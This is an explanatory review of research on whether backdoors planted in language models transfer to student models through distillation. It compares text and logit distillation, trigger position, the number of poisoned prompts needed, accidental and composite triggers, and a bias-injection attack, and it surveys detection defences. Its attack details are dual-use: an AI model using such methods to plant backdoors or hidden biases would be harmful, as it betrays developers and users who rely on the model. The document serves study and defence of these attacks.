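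### Where in the prompt the trigger works

Sumit and colleagues also tested their models with the trigger in the position not used in training. Qwen and Llama teachers trained with the trigger at the end refused on only 8% to 14% of inputs that had it elsewhere. The three Gemma teachers generalised further. They were also trained with the trigger only at the end, but they refused on 44%, 84% and 89% of inputs that had it in the middle.

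The Gemma students did not inherit this wider range. Their backdoor worked mainly when the trigger was at the end of the input, where it had appeared in their training data. They refused 85% to 88% of those inputs, but only 10% to 14% of inputs with the trigger in the middle. Gemma students trained without a teacher showed almost the same restriction. A tester who knew the trigger but tried it only in the middle of a prompt would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor had hardly transferred.

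When students trained with randomly placed triggers learned the backdoor, they responded to the trigger in both the middle and the end of a prompt, though not always equally. The Llama students refused 46% of inputs with the trigger in the middle and 76% with it at the end. These models may be more sensitive to an odd string at the end of a prompt.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the position of the trigger makes little difference to backdoored models, and that substitute trigger words can also set off the harmful behaviour. The Gemma teachers fit that description, but the Qwen and Llama teachers with an appended trigger do not. Whether position matters seems to depend on the model and on how the attacker trained it, so a tester cannot assume that a trigger will work in any position, especially in a student.

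### How many triggered prompts it takes

For Qwen, Sumit and colleagues varied the number of triggered prompts among the 3,000. The table gives the students' selectivity.

| Triggered prompts | String at the end | String at random | Sentence at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | −0.004 | −0.002 |
| 60 | 0.008 | −0.007 | 0.129 |
| 150 | 0.513 | −0.026 | 0.399 |
| 300 | 0.535 | 0.006 | 0.379 |

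The appended string began to work somewhere between 60 and 150 triggered prompts. Students trained with 60 refused 7% of triggered inputs, hardly more than they refused with control strings, while students trained with 150 refused 95%. Another 150 prompts raised the refusal rate little and did not make the students any more precise. The planted sentence began to work with fewer examples, perhaps because a long phrase is easier to detect than two letters.

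These figures do not show whether the number of triggered prompts matters or their share of the dataset, because the researchers did not vary the dataset's size. Sixty prompts out of 3,000 are 2%, and 150 are 5%. The difference matters to a developer with a million prompts, for whom 5% would be 50,000 triggered prompts and 150 would be only 0.015%.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the number of poisoned documents and the amount of clean text separately. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch on ordinary text mixed with documents that pair a trigger with gibberish. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest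 models, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

Fine-tuning, which is closer to distillation, gave the same result. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data hardly affected it.

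If distillation behaves the same way, 150 triggered prompts could be enough in a set of 52,000 (0.3%) or a million (0.015%). Adding clean prompts would then give the developer little protection. But the figure of 150 comes from one small model and one kind of trigger, so it may not apply generally. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments per training step) raised the number of examples needed, and GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more than Llama did. The backdoor also faded almost completely when all the poisoned examples came first and a long run of clean ones followed. Distillation sets are normally shuffled, which favours the attacker.

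### Phrases and topics that occur naturally

A trigger can also get into the prompts without a deliberate attack. If a share $f$ of all prompts contain the trigger and the developer draws $n$ prompts independently, the expected number of triggered prompts is $nf$, and the chance of at least one is close to

$$1 - e^{-nf}$$

The table gives the expected number of triggered prompts in a set of 52,000 prompts, the size of Alpaca. The last column gives the dataset size at which that number reaches 150, the smallest number that planted the appended-string backdoor in Qwen.

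| Share of prompts with the trigger | Expected number in 52,000 | Chance of at least one | Prompts for 150 expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 5% | 150 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 41% | 15 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 99% | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 52 | practically 100% | 150,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 520 | practically 100% | 15,000 |

Even a fairly rare phrase is likely to match one or two prompts by accident, but those matches would probably do nothing. In a set of this size, the trigger would have to occur in about one prompt in 350 to reach 150 examples. A meaningless string is far rarer than that, but an everyday phrase might be common enough, and a topic easily could be. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, describes attacks in which the trigger is the prompt's meaning, topic or sentence structure. If an attacker chose cooking as the topic, a general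 set of instructions would probably contain hundreds of triggered prompts.

Part of a trigger is sometimes enough to set off a backdoor, so more prompts may activate it than contain the full trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested backdoored models with random selections of tokens from a five-token trigger. A single token set off the backdoor about half the time in a 270-million-parameter Gemma model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model responded often once three or more of the tokens were present, while Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was less sensitive to fragments. A developer whose prompts never contain the whole trigger could still collect answers that show the target behaviour. An attacker can sharply reduce accidental activation by using a backdoor that needs several trigger words in different parts of the prompt, as *Lethe* describes.

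A backdoor that makes the teacher comply with harmful requests shows in far fewer answers than one that makes it refuse or switch language, because the prompt must be harmful as well as triggered. If 1% of 52,000 prompts are on the trigger topic, a refusal or language-switching backdoor would show in the answers to all 520. If one prompt in a thousand is a harmful request, independently of topic, the expected number of harmful requests on the trigger topic is 52,000 × 0.01 × 0.001, or about 0.5.

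The same visibility gives the developer a chance to notice the backdoor. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a trigger tends to make a backdoored model's output less random. A request for a poem normally has many possible answers, but with the trigger present the model may give one fixed reply. A developer who doesn't know the trigger could therefore look for near-identical answers to unrelated prompts. This check would flag Sumit and colleagues' training sets, which contained the same refusal about 150 times. It would be less useful for a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code, because the code would differ from prompt to prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that randomness fell less for that kind of backdoor.

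### Prompts that a model writes

Developers sometimes have a language model write the prompts instead of collecting them from people. If they use the teacher for this, the attacker's training may affect the prompts as well as the answers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models often reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor. They gave each model only the marker that opens a user's turn, so the model had to write the user's message itself. The models frequently wrote a complete poisoned example, including the trigger, the prompt and the target behaviour. The researchers collected 6,120 outputs from 12 versions of Phi-4-mini with the same backdoor and compared them with the training data. The training examples that appeared most often all contained the trigger, and the models reproduced a wider variety of poisoned examples than of clean ones.

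Bullwinkel and colleagues use this leak to find backdoors. Their scanner gathers such outputs, picks out recurring strings, and tests which of them change the model's behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The leak is also a danger to developers who distil, because starting a model at the user's turn is an easy way to obtain realistic instructions. A developer who did this with a backdoored teacher could unintentionally fill the prompt set with triggers.

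It is uncertain how often this would happen in ordinary use. Bullwinkel and colleagues were trying to extract training data and ran 510 sampling settings on each model. Some settings favoured the model's most probable outputs, which is better for recovering memorised text than for generating the varied prompts a developer wants. The triggers were also fixed strings, which a model can memorise word for word.

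*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a much weaker leak for a backdoor whose trigger is closer to a topic. The backdoor responds to messages that express an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 outputs from the model without a prompt, at an ordinary sampling setting. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, and it was too matter-of-fact to trigger the backdoor.

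That result doesn't rule out enough triggers in a large dataset to pass on the backdoor. If none of 512 samples contains a working trigger, the true share could still be as high as about 0.6%, by the usual 95% bound of three divided by the number of samples. In 52,000 machine-written prompts, that would be around 300, twice the number that planted the appended string in Qwen.

#### Data-free distillation in image classifiers

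Researchers had already found a similar problem in image classifiers. In data-free distillation, the developer has the teacher but not the images it learned from, so must use substitutes. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether students picked up ten backdoors from teachers that sort small photographs into ten classes. Distillation on 10,000 clean photographs of the usual kind did not pass on the backdoors. Each of three data-free methods passed on between three and eight of the ten, with attack success rates above 90%.

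Two of the three methods generate their own images by searching for inputs on which teacher and student disagree most:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\bigr)$$

Here $T(x)$ and $S(x)$ are the class probabilities that the teacher and student give to an image $x$. At first the student has not learned to respond to the trigger. If an image of a cat carries the trigger, the teacher may classify it as an aeroplane while the student still classifies it as a cat. Because this disagreement is large, a search for images on which the two models disagree can produce something close to the trigger, even though nobody supplied one. The teacher then labels the image as an aeroplane, and the student learns the backdoor from it.

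The third method cuts its training images out of a single picture, and the teacher does not help choose them. Some backdoors still passed to the student. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's class probabilities rather than to triggers in the images.

The defence first looks for suspicious images by scrambling some of the connections in the teacher's last layers and checking whether the teacher classifies each image differently. Ordinary images usually lose their class, because their classification depends on many features at once. Images with a trigger tend to keep it, because the backdoor relies on only a few strong connections. The defence then steers the search for training images away from these suspicious ones or gives them less weight in training. Afterwards, it looks for small image changes that would alter the student's answers across many inputs, and trains the student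 to resist them.

Unlike these images, prompts written by a language model are not designed to make the teacher and student disagree. The closest equivalent would be for a developer to filter a large pool of prompts, keeping those on which teacher and student differ most. This is a sensible way to avoid wasting computation on what the student already knows, but it would also favour any triggered prompts in the pool.

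### Bias that needs no trigger

An attacker who only wants to change the teacher's ordinary answers does not need to get a trigger into the prompts. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only add a few examples to the teacher's training data. The examples do their task properly but also recommend a fictional shop. The teacher was a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, and the student, with 2 billion, trained on the text of the teacher's answers to 5,000 prompts from ten tasks.

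In one version of the attack, 25 of the teacher's 10,000 training examples contained the advertisement, all of them summaries of product reviews. The teacher then advertised the shop in 69.4% of its review summaries and the student in 76.9%. Neither did so in other tasks. In the other version, 50 examples contained the advertisement, and they covered a range of tasks. On the ten distillation tasks, the teacher advertised the shop in 69.2% of answers and the student in 73.6%. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the rate was 5.6% for the teacher and 33.4% for the student.

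Chaudhari and colleagues describe this as amplification. The evidence is thin for review summaries, where the difference of 7.5 points is smaller than the variation they report for the teacher over three runs. The increase on unfamiliar tasks is far too large to dismiss in that way, and is probably due to the composition of the training data. The advertisement appeared in 0.5% of the teacher's training examples but in roughly 70% of the student's, or about 3,500 answers from ten different tasks, so the student's training was much more likely to make it a normal part of any answer.

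The bias spread through text-only distillation. Adding the teacher's probabilities raised the rates by at most 4%, because the data already contained so many biased answers.

The version limited to review summaries is close to a backdoor with a topic as its trigger, since the student learns to advertise in one kind of task and behave normally in the rest. But here the trigger is an ordinary task that the developer would include anyway, and about 350 of the 500 review summaries in the training set would contain the advertisement. Anyone who read a few dozen of them could notice the same shop recurring. Chaudhari and colleagues also tried automatic checks (filters for improbable text, bias detectors and language models as graders) and found that none was an adequate defence.

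## What the teacher's token probabilities carry that its text does not

Planting a backdoor may make the teacher slightly more likely to refuse even when the trigger is absent. This increase can be clear in the teacher's token probabilities even when it is too small to noticeably raise the number of refusals in the collected answers.

### A refusal that the teacher hardly ever writes

Suppose a clean teacher has a 0.0001 probability of starting its answer to an ordinary prompt with a refusal, and the backdoor raises this to 0.001. In 3,000 sampled answers, the expected number of refusals rises from 0.3 to 3. The backdoored teacher still has a 5% chance of producing no refusals, and a developer who noticed three would have little reason to worry. In logit distillation, the student receives the raised probability at the start of all 3,000 answers.

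The slopes of the two losses show what this does to training. Let $z$ be the student's score for the token that opens a refusal, $q$ the probability the student gives that token, and $p$ the teacher's probability. At the first position of an answer,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\partial z} = q - r, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}}}{\partial z} = q - p$$

where $r$ is 1 if the teacher's sampled answer opens with that token and 0 if it does not. Training moves the score against the slope. If the student starts at $q = 0.0001$, logit distillation pushes the score up by 0.0009 on every prompt. Text-only distillation pushes it up by almost 1 on three prompts and down by 0.0001 on the other 2,997. Both sets of pushes add up to about 2.7, but the total for text depends on luck. With one refusal in the data it would be 0.7, and with none it would be −0.3.

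If the backdoor raised the probability of refusal equally on every prompt, the student would only learn to refuse more often in general. To learn about a trigger, the student has to learn which prompts make a refusal more likely. Suppose the backdoor raises the probability to 0.001 only on the 150 prompts that contain a certain word, as it might if that word were part of a composite trigger. The expected number of refusals on those prompts is 0.15, so there is an 86% chance that the text contains none. The token probabilities would still show a tenfold increase on those 150 prompts and no increase on the other 2,850.

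If the backdoored and clean teachers differ only in this way, the earlier limit on transfer through text is 0.32, so the backdoor can raise the probability of any outcome for the student by at most 32 percentage points. Logit distillation has no such limit, because the student receives the probabilities directly and does not have to infer them from samples. A developer with only text would need about 10,000 answers to each prompt, or 30 million in all, to see ten refusals where the probability of refusal is 0.001.

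### The same answers with and without probabilities

Mansurov and colleagues compared the two methods on a fixed set of prompts. Their teachers were a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Gemma 4 model that they call Gemma-4B. Each teacher had two students from its own family, one of the same size and one smaller. The target behaviour was a fixed refusal sentence. The four triggers were a made-up word, two five-digit numbers, and a composite of three common words.

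Each student trained on either 3,000 open questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions, with the teacher's answers, or 3,000 number sequences that the teacher had continued. Text-only students trained on the sampled tokens, and logit students trained to match the teacher's probabilities for its 1,000 most likely tokens at each position. The refusal in the worked example would be among those 1,000, because 1,000 other tokens cannot all have a probability of at least 0.001 as well.

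A language model then judged whether each response was a refusal. The table gives refusal rates averaged over the four triggers and, for the students, also over the four models. The rates without the trigger follow from the differences Mansurov and colleagues report.

| Model | Refusals with trigger | Refusals without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored teachers | 99.6% | 3.6% |
| Students before distillation | 2.2% | 0.9% |
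| Text, number sequences | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Text, Dolly | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Probabilities, number sequences | 9.9% | 1.9% |
| Probabilities, Dolly | 31.0% | 3.7% |

Across both datasets, logit students refused 20.47% of triggered prompts, compared with 1.72% for text-only students and 2.19% for the same models before distillation. No text-only student refused more than 5.5% with any trigger, and the two that reached 5.5% had refused at least as often before distillation.

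Results for logit students varied widely by trigger and model. Each cell gives the percentage of triggered prompts the student refused after distillation on Dolly and on number sequences.

| Trigger | Qwen 1.7B | Qwen 0.6B | Gemma-4B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite trigger | 69.0 / 9.0 | 19.0 / 6.5 | 85.5 / 2.0 | 56.5 / 2.5 |
| Made-up word | 16.5 / 8.0 | 11.0 / 6.5 | 41.5 / 10.5 | 17.0 / 5.5 |
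| One five-digit number | 10.5 / 7.0 | 6.5 / 6.5 | 44.0 / 35.0 | 27.0 / 12.5 |
| Another five-digit number | 17.0 / 15.0 | 7.0 / 8.5 | 46.0 / 16.0 | 22.5 / 7.5 |

The composite trigger passed best on Dolly and, on average, worst on number sequences. In Gemma-4B, its rate was 85.5% on Dolly and 2.0% on number sequences. We would expect this from the worked example, because the trigger's words are common in Dolly and never occur in a list of numbers. Mansurov and colleagues included the numeric triggers hoping that these would pass more easily through number sequences. The numeric triggers did pass somewhat better than the other two, but much of that advantage comes from the single result of 35.0%.

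The larger students inherited more of the backdoor than the smaller ones. On Dolly, the average over the four triggers was 54% for Gemma-4B and 31% for Gemma-2B, and 28% for the larger Qwen student and 11% for the smaller. Size may not be the reason, because only the larger student in each family started from the weights its teacher had before the attack.

Mansurov and colleagues ran most conditions only once, so their results don't show how much a second student trained the same way would differ. The rates come in steps of half a point, which implies 200 test prompts. That sample size alone gives a rate of 41.5% a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The difference between 1.72% and 2.19% is too small to interpret. The gap between text and probabilities on Dolly is more reliable, because it appears in all sixteen combinations of student and trigger.

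### How normal the teachers were without the trigger

A teacher that behaved exactly like a clean one on ordinary prompts could not have passed on the backdoor, even through its probabilities. These teachers did not match clean ones exactly. The Qwen teachers refused 4% to 5.5% of prompts without the trigger, compared with 0.5% for the same model before the attack. The Gemma teachers were almost normal, refusing 2% to 2.5% compared with 1.5%.

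On prompts without the trigger, Mansurov and colleagues report that the planted sentence had an average log-probability per token of −0.27 for the Qwen teachers and −0.49 for the Gemma teachers. These correspond to typical probabilities of 76% and 61% for each token, given the earlier ones. The sentence is about 22 tokens long, so the probability of the whole sentence was roughly 0.3% for Qwen and 0.002% for Gemma. It was below one in $10^{30}$ for the untampered models, though their figures exist only with the stray trigger string.

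So the backdoor had already altered ordinary behaviour, but in Gemma hardly any of the change would appear in text. At a probability of 0.002% per answer, the complete planted sentence would appear an expected 0.06 times in 3,000 answers. The 0.002% is based on an average of logarithms, so the sentence may have been much more likely on a few prompts.

The large share of poisoned examples in the teachers' fine-tuning data probably contributed. Half of the roughly 1,000 examples contained the trigger and the refusal, compared with 10% in Sumit and colleagues' experiments. A model that sees the same refusal in half its examples may well become more likely to refuse in general, and a smaller share might leave less in the probabilities for a student to learn. Mansurov and colleagues did not vary the share.

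The students' probabilities also cast some doubt on the claim that the teacher's text passed on none of the backdoor. The next table shows the typical probability per token that students distilled on Dolly assigned to the planted sentence on triggered prompts, calculated from the average log-probability.

| Student | Before distillation | After text | After probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.7B | 0.7% | 11% | 35% |
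| Qwen 0.6B | 9% | 13% | 20% |
| Gemma-4B | 4% | 25% | 56% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.3% | 22% | 37% |

Text-only distillation made the planted sentence more likely in all four students, but not enough to make them refuse. Some of this increase may be unrelated to the backdoor, because training on any teacher's answers to Dolly could make such a sentence more likely. A student of a clean teacher would show how much, but Mansurov and colleagues did not train one for the refusal experiments. Even in the best logit student, the whole sentence remained very unlikely. The students that refused used other words, so an exact-match test would have missed their refusals.

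It is also uncertain whether the refusal's own probability explains all of the transfer. At 0.002% it would add almost nothing to the loss, and planting the backdoor will have shifted the probabilities of many other tokens too. Leaving the refusal tokens out of the loss would test this. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran the equivalent test on a preference for bears in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. Their students matched the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. When they excluded 43 animal-name tokens from the loss, the transfer of the preference dropped sharply but did not vanish. If backdoors behave the same way, most of the effect comes from small increases in the probability of the target behaviour, and the rest from changes in the probabilities of tokens with no obvious connection to it.

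### A rare word that no prompt contained

The composite trigger's words occurred in the Dolly prompts, but the made-up word did not. Gemma-4B still refused 41.5% of prompts that contained the made-up word, compared with 4% of prompts without it. The rule seems to have passed to a student that never saw its condition. One would not expect this from either the failure of six published backdoors to pass through probabilities or Sumit and colleagues' results.

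Gemma-4B may instead have learned to refuse whenever a prompt contains something out of place. Its refusal rates for the three single-string triggers were 41.5%, 44.0% and 46.0%, close enough to suggest that it reacted to all three in the same way. The untampered model already refused 4% to 5.5% of prompts with these strings and 1.5% without them, so distillation may have amplified an existing tendency. The teachers could easily have taught a rule this broad, since some of Sumit and colleagues' teachers refused on half or more of all control strings.

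The students' replies fit this explanation. The larger Qwen students named the trigger as the problem in 5 of 16, 6 of 30 and 3 of 14 refusals for the three single-string triggers. (These totals match the rates of the students trained on number sequences.) One student declined to list countries to visit because the number in the request looked like a mistaken year. Mansurov and colleagues interpret such replies as an invented reason that passed to the students along with the backdoor, but a model that had only become quicker to refuse malformed requests would write the same thing.

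Mansurov and colleagues did not use control strings, which would distinguish between the two readings. If the student refused 40% of prompts containing any odd word, its selectivity would be near zero, and it would have inherited a general reluctance. Sumit and colleagues used control strings, and their students, which learned partly from probabilities, still showed practically no selectivity without triggered prompts.

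The two studies may therefore not conflict. Sumit and colleagues counted only refusals that opened with the planted wording, and Mansurov and colleagues' students would all have scored zero on that exact-match test. Sumit and colleagues also gave the probabilities only half the weight in the loss, and none of their students started from the same weights as its teacher. Any of these differences could explain the different results, and no experiment has yet varied them one at a time.

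### Benchmark knowledge passed through text as well

Mansurov and colleagues repeated their comparison with a different hidden property. They trained teachers on questions from one of two benchmarks, GPQA (difficult science questions) or ARC-Challenge (school science questions). They then distilled the teachers on Dolly answers or number sequences, neither of which contained benchmark text. The GPQA teachers had seen the test questions, while the ARC teachers had seen only the separate training set.

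In this case, training on the teacher's text alone raised the GPQA score, averaged over four students, from 26.3% to 29.4% with number sequences and to 31.1% with Dolly answers. Training on the teacher's probabilities gave 28.2% and 31.1%, so the probabilities added nothing. For the smaller Qwen model, Mansurov and colleagues also trained students of a teacher that had not been trained on a benchmark. The table compares these students with those of the benchmark-trained teachers. Before distillation, the model scored 26.3% on GPQA and 50.0% on ARC.

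| Training signal | GPQA: untouched / trained teacher | ARC: untouched / trained teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Text, number sequences | 28.3 / 29.8 | 47.4 / 56.3 |
| Probabilities, number sequences | 28.3 / 29.3 | 52.0 / 55.5 |
| Text, Dolly | 26.3 / 31.3 | 49.2 / 57.3 |
| Probabilities, Dolly | 25.8 / 29.8 | 49.0 / 56.7 |

The ARC results are stronger evidence than the GPQA results. GPQA has only 198 questions, and most students started near the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The 1.5-point advantage for the text of number sequences amounts to three questions. On ARC, the Qwen students gain 8 to 9 points from text, but the Gemma students show no such gain, which Mansurov and colleagues attribute to the Gemma models' already high scores. This explanation fits Gemma-4B, at 89%, better than Gemma-2B, at 78%. Another possible explanation is that the Gemma teacher had no improvement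 to pass on, since it scored 88.6% after its training on ARC, slightly below the untampered model.

Mansurov and colleagues explain the contrast by how broadly each property affects the teacher's output. They argue that benchmark training changes the output in many places, including answers on other subjects, so samples of ordinary text contain traces of that training. A backdoor changes the output only when the trigger is present.

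If the backdoor had not changed the teacher's output on prompts without the trigger, it could not have passed to students through the probabilities, but it did. The planted sentence had become far more probable on those prompts, but the change was mostly in tokens that the teacher seldom chose. How often a property changes the sampled tokens seems to predict transfer through text better than whether the property is conditional.

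An experiment by Dubiński and colleagues supports this version. They taught a Qwen teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network and then trained students on its answers to unrelated prompts. When a student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens, its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. The predictions of a student trained on sampled tokens explained none of the variation, although that student did learn the task's format, giving four whole numbers every time, which the untrained model did in only 0.1% of cases. The experiment did not involve a trigger.

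*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports something similar for models that researchers had deliberately given hidden quirks, such as inventing citations. Logit distillation, which trains students on the teacher's token probabilities, passed on the quirks much faster than training on text. Students trained this way also admitted to the quirks more often, especially the quirks that showed least in the training data.

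### When the prompts do contain the trigger

The advantage of probabilities over text shrinks when the teacher's answers contain the target behaviour. Fu and colleagues trained Llama students on a fixed set of answers from a backdoored Llama teacher of the same size, with the trigger in 2% of the prompts. Students that saw only text complied with 56.7% of triggered harmful requests, compared with 61.7% for students that matched the full probabilities. Both figures have a reported spread of 8 to 10 points, so the difference may be noise. In Mansurov and colleagues' trigger-free experiments on Dolly, the corresponding averages were 1.3% for text and 31.0% for probabilities.

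Fu and colleagues also showed that a teacher's token probabilities can pass on a backdoor when the training text contains no example of it. They used on-policy distillation, in which the students write the answers, and discarded every harmful answer before training. The students still acquired the backdoor, so it must have passed through the probabilities the teacher assigned to tokens in the harmless answers.

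To test what in those probabilities mattered, the researchers paired each triggered prompt with a version that had no trigger. They averaged the teacher's log-probabilities over the two and trained the student to match that average on both. The training target was then the same with or without the trigger, and the difference in the student's behaviour between the two cases fell almost to zero. However, these students saw the trigger during training, so the experiment does not explain how a student could react to a trigger that was in none of its training prompts.

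### The few probabilities that commercial interfaces return

A developer who distils a proprietary model cannot obtain 1,000 probabilities per position. According to a survey of interfaces in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek return probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens, and Alibaba returns at most 5 for its Qwen models. Whether a backdoor could pass to a student through so few probabilities depends on where the tokens that reveal it rank.

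A token is certain to be among the top 20 only if its probability exceeds 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. The refusal token in the worked example, at 0.1%, could easily rank in the top 20 at the start of an answer, where a few openings have nearly all the probability, but probably would not in the middle of a sentence. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a paper on detecting safety failures from a model's probabilities, found that only 2–3% of the refusal tokens on its list appeared in the top 20.

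No published test seems to have trained a student on a backdoored teacher's probabilities for its top 20 or fewer tokens, using prompts without the trigger. In the closest experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used the top 32. Their teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, and they trained the student to match its probabilities on number sequences. The student then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's name. The teacher and student shared a base model, which few developers can arrange when the teacher is proprietary.

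Other traits have passed to students through smaller sets of the teacher's top tokens. Tang and colleagues varied how many of these tokens the loss included and found that a preference for bears transferred at every setting they could evaluate. Transfer was strongest with 5 to 30 tokens and weaker with the full vocabulary. One reason may be that tokens related to the animal entered the biased teacher's top 10 more than a hundred times as often as the untuned model's. The models had only 160 million parameters, and the trait was a favourite animal rather than a conditional rule like a backdoor.

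Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, studied a backdoor using the teacher's probabilities for 4 or 16 tokens per position, but their prompts included the trigger. In one comparison, 1% of the prompts for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student contained it. After 12 passes through the data, the student complied with more than 40% of triggered harmful requests with either number of tokens, and with almost none when it learned only from the teacher's probability for the token the student had sampled. A handful of probabilities can therefore speed up transfer considerably. But these were probabilities for the tokens the student ranked highest, whereas a commercial interface returns those the teacher ranks highest.

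Some developers who lack access to a teacher's probabilities use those of a substitute model. Chen and colleagues trained an open Llama model on text from GPT-4, then distilled the Llama model's probabilities into a smaller student. The student gets a full distribution at every position, but the substitute learned about the original teacher only from text. If that text contains no trace of a backdoor, the substitute's probabilities cannot pass the teacher's backdoor to the student, although the substitute could introduce a backdoor of its own.

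## Triggers designed to survive distillation

Earlier backdoors largely failed to reach students. De Muri and colleagues suspected that this was because the trigger words hardly ever occur in distillation prompts, so they designed a trigger of three words that are common in those prompts but rarely appear together. Because the full combination is rare, the teacher should look normal while it answers the developer's prompts. But each word alone slightly raises the probability of the target behaviour, and a student that learns to match the teacher's probabilities is trained on these small increases thousands of times.

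### From one word to the full trigger

Suppose a backdoor makes the teacher answer in French when a prompt contains all three trigger words, one of which is "three". The developer's prompts include "Name three uses for a brick". This prompt would not activate a perfect backdoor, since the other two words are missing. But the teacher learned the rule from examples and has only partly learned that all three words are necessary, so "three" acts as a partial cue.

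A clean teacher might start this answer in French with probability 0.0001, while in the backdoored teacher the cue raises that probability to 0.002. As with the refusals discussed earlier, the sampled text will rarely show this increase, but a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities will learn it.

A simplified student shows what many such increases add up to. Treat the choice between French and English as a single decision, and let $q$ be the student's probability of French. Its log-odds are

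$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the prompt contains trigger word $i$ and 0 otherwise, $w_i$ is the weight the student gives to that word, and $b$ covers everything else. If the teacher's probability of French is $p$, the slope of the logit distillation loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}}}{\partial w_i} = (q-p)\,x_i$$

A prompt with "three" raises both that word's weight and $b$, because $p$ is larger than $q$, while a prompt without it leaves the weight unchanged. Prompts with none of the trigger words lower $b$ again, since the teacher hardly ever favours French on them. After many prompts, the student has a low $b$ and a positive weight for each trigger word.

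In this example, each word multiplies the odds of French by about 20. The student's probability of French is 0.01% with no trigger word, 0.2% with one, about 4% with two and about 44% with all three. By adding up three separate associations, the student has learned to respond to the full trigger without seeing it. A real language model does not simply add them, but training pushes its weights in the same direction.

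De Muri and colleagues infer this mechanism by looking at which backdoors transferred. They don't report the teacher's probabilities on prompts with a single trigger word, or any tests of students on prompts with only one or two of the words. If the simplified account is right, a student should show the target behaviour noticeably more often when a prompt contains two of the words than when it contains none, and the student will have learned a less exact rule than the one the attacker planted.

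The mechanism is harder to picture when the target behaviour is compliance with harmful requests, since ordinary prompts don't elicit it. The backdoor could still slightly change the teacher's output probabilities on those prompts, for instance by making an apologetic opening less likely or an eager one more likely. The student would then have to generalize that change from ordinary requests to harmful ones.

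### Results on four sets of prompts

The main experiments used a Llama 3.1 teacher with 8 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 student with 3 billion. The attacker expected the developer to use Alpaca and fitted the trigger to it. With the trigger, the teachers complied with 99.0% of harmful requests or answered 92.1% of ordinary messages in French. Without the trigger, the rates were 3.1% and 4.4%.

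De Muri and colleagues then distilled these teachers on Alpaca and on three datasets that the attacker had not anticipated. The table shows how often the students produced the target behaviour, averaged over three runs. It also shows how many times the trigger words occur per 100 prompts, calculated from the published word counts and dataset sizes.

| Distillation prompts | Trigger words per 100 prompts | Prompts with all three | Harmful compliance, with / without trigger | French, with / without trigger |
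|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general) | 27 | 128 | 23.9 / 1.9 | 62.8 / 1.9 |
| CodeAlpaca (programming) | 33 | 3 | 8.9 / 2.3 | 50.2 / 1.9 |
| ShareGPT (real chats) | 11 | 39 | 7.8 / 2.2 | 13.4 / 3.5 |
| OpenMathInstruct2 (mathematics) | 9 | 0 | 24.0 / 15.8 | 10.6 / 0.2 |

By chance, 128 of the Alpaca prompts contained all three trigger words. If the French teacher reacted to these as it did to inserted triggers, it answered about 118 of them in French, and its student trained directly on examples of the rule. Sumit and colleagues planted a backdoor in a small Qwen model with about that many examples. But accidental triggers probably don't explain most of the transfer, because only three of the 20,000 CodeAlpaca prompts contained the full trigger, and the CodeAlpaca student still answered half of all triggered messages in French.

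The frequency of the individual trigger words predicts the French results better. The words appear about three times as often in Alpaca and CodeAlpaca as in the other two datasets, and students trained on those two answered in French several times as often. CodeAlpaca has slightly more trigger words than Alpaca, but students trained on it had a weaker backdoor, perhaps because one of the three words is rare there. Four datasets are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in subject and size.

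Transfer to unanticipated datasets is much less convincing for harmful compliance. On ShareGPT and CodeAlpaca, the trigger raised the compliance rate by only 5.6 and 6.6 points, or 17 to 20 responses out of 300. Students of a clean teacher complied with 9% of harmful requests on both datasets without a trigger. Using the trigger on the backdoored teacher's students would therefore have produced no more harmful answers than asking the clean teacher's students without it.

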